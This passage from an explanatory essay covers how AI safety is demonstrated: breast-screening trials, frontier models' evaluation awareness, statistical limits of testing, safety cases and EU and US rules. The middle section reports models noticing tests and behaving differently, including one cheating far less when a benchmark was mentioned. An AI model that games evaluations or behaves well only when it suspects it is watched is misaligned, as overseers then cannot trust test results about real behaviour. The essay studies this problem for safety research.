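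Nobody needed a proof about the network to learn this. Screening mistakes are common enough to count in a trial, since even two radiologists without AI missed about a quarter of the cancers. The women in the trial came from the population the programme will keep screening. A radiologist also looked at every scan, so the hospital did not depend on the network alone. A proof of local robustness would have added little, because it would not show that the network's answers are right.

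Results from one country may not hold in another, where the women and the scanners differ, but researchers can check this too. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of about 116,000 cases, an AI system maintained its performance across five screening services. It detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader, though it would have recalled more women for further tests (6.5% against 5.5%).

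The review *Augmentation or erosion* finds the strongest evidence that AI improves medical care in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have run randomised trials. Few other uses of AI in medicine have evidence this good. In both, the software has one narrow job and doctors eventually find out whether it was right. A hospital that wants a chatbot to suggest diagnoses can't assume it will see the same benefit.

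### Models that suspect they are in a test

A mammography network gives the same answer to the same scan whether or not the scan is part of a trial. A frontier model may respond differently when it is being tested, because it can detect signs of a test and adjust its answer. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

In 96% of the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release test runs, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. Chinese models such as Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being evaluated, as Constantin reported in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026).

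A model may consider the possibility of a test without behaving differently because of it. In the worst case, though, it always behaves well when it suspects a test. If 10,000 tests produce no failure, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate. If the model was suspicious in 96% of them, only the other 400 are informative, and the limit rises to 0.75%, 25 times as high. Even this limit assumes that those 400 tests resemble real use, but they may just be the easiest ones to mistake for it.

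How far awareness changes behaviour is less clear:

- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by mentioning a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison comes from a single task.
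- Anthropic's own investigators looked for signs inside Mythos 5.2 that it was treating an audit as a test and that this had shaped a choice it made. They found them in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.
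- At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. A correct description and an incorrect one moved its results in opposite directions.

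The OpenAI result suggests that models sometimes behave worse when someone is watching, although people tend to assume they only behave better. Tests may therefore exaggerate the danger. This is still a problem for anyone who wants to use the 3/n rule, which needs tests that predict real behaviour, not just tests that err on the safe side for some models.

Developers can reduce the problem by measuring behaviour in real use, and Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI has started to track the gap. A popular assistant handles so many conversations that even rare faults soon show up. But this approach requires releasing the model first, so it suits faults that people can notice and correct, and is a poor way to learn whether a model would help someone start an epidemic.

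### When is a lack of proof a reason to refuse?

The Swedish trial and the tests of frontier models suggest that the answer depends mainly on how rare a failure has to be. Suppose an AI agent carries out a million tasks a year, and a certain kind of failure would kill thousands of people. Three million realistic tests without a failure would rule out only failure rates above one in a million, so the agent could still cause one such disaster a year. Without a proof, there is good reason not to deploy such an agent with the power to cause the disaster, since no practical amount of testing could replace a proof.

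Demanding a proof would do more harm than good where each failure does limited harm and people can count the failures. In breast screening, it would leave tumours undetected to avoid a risk that the trial has already measured. An assistant that drafts letters is a similar case if somebody reads the letters before sending them.

Most frontier models belong in both groups, because the same model that drafts letters could also help with an attack. Developers therefore need to decide about each use separately, and narrowing is often the best option for the dangerous ones. For example, a verified program can block an agent's access to a power grid so that the agent cannot shut it down. But nobody can list every way a capable model might cause serious harm, so developers are relying on judgement for the ways nobody thought of. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*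 (2026), developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended.

The case for refusing is therefore much stronger for frontier systems than for medical imaging. The best objections are that refusing can also do harm, such as delaying medical research, and that one company's refusal does not stop its competitors. The second objection is a reason to seek common rules, but it does not make the unverified system safer.

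### Safety cases

A developer who decides to deploy a system without a full proof can at least make a safety case, which is an argument from evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and makers of aircraft and cars now use it too. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top, supporting claims below it and evidence at the bottom.

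For the shuttle bus, the main claim might be that the bus does not hit anyone. One supporting claim, backed by a formal proof, would be that the monitor always brakes in time if the distance it receives is accurate. Another, backed by tests on thousands of scenes, would be that the distance is accurate to within 2 metres. A safety case can therefore combine a conditional guarantee with statistical evidence that its condition holds, and readers can see which parts have not been proved.

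Frontier developers have adopted the idea. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report bases its assessment of misalignment on eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company has considered enough possible threats. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. The next month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic released the models based on its evaluations, with extra safeguards for general users.

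Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who come from the older tradition of safety engineering, argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that research on safety cases for frontier AI has adopted the term without enough of the method. They mainly object that these cases concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because the test planes didn't crash. In their view, a proper safety case would begin before training, record each hazard and what the developer did about it, and continue until the model is retired.

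Feakins and colleagues also find gaps in the arguments themselves. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on test results, with no argument for why those results support it. Another framework counts only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. The researchers ask whether a faulty goal becomes a hazard only once the damage reaches that size.

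Much of this criticism is persuasive, but the comparison with aircraft has limits. An engineer can calculate how much more load a thicker wing spar will bear, whereas an AI developer who changes the training data usually has to test the model to find out what happened. Documenting the decision is good practice, but most of the evidence that it worked comes from tests, which the model may be able to distinguish from ordinary use.

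British safety regulators' rule that a risk be made "as low as reasonably practicable" is also hard to apply to extreme harms. It lets a developer stop reducing a risk when the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues note that the severity of an existential catastrophe seems infinite, and suggest that the rule eases this difficulty. It is hard to see how, because no cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm. Somebody would have to put a finite value on the harm or accept that the rule forbids deployment.

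According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that safety cases have bad effects on people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence instead. Safety engineers have a similar worry about "paper safety", where a company decides to release a product and then writes a document to justify it. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout development. That is probably right, but a company that wants to release its model will be tempted to write a safety case that only justifies the release.

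They have little hope that formal methods will help with general-purpose networks, partly because people have long doubted that these methods are practical even for modest software. That reason is weaker now that AI can write proofs easily, but specifying what a system should do is still as hard as before.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that assess credit or sort job applications. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lives (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). It leaves the methods of measurement largely to benchmarks, which the European Commission is to encourage. Providers must also state a system's accuracy in its instructions (European Commission, *Article 15*).

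Article 15 does not require formal proof. The research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS translates the article into practical steps. For accuracy and robustness, its *Article 15* page lists documented error rates and reports of robustness tests. A bank could include a proof about its tree ensemble in such a report, but it could also meet the requirement with good tests of an opaque network.

The Act's transparency rule, Article 13, requires that people who use a high-risk system can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and that the system comes with instructions describing its capabilities and limits. This is weaker than requiring an interpretable model, since a person can learn what a risk score means and when to distrust it without knowing how the model computed it.

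These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone systems, including those for credit assessment, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the start date is now 2 August 2028.

Frontier models come under different provisions. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that Article 15 binds only high-risk systems, while Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models, including with adversarial tests, and to reduce the risks they find, but it does not require a proof either.

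Aviation comes closest to an exception, because its engineers already use formal methods for conventional software. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning treats formal methods as one possible way to show that a model is robust, but does not require them.

In early December 2026, the US Congress had three major proposals on frontier AI before it, but none had become law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in the publication Transformer. Each would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Officials would base their decisions largely on evaluations, so they too would have to work out how a model behaves when it does not suspect it is being tested.
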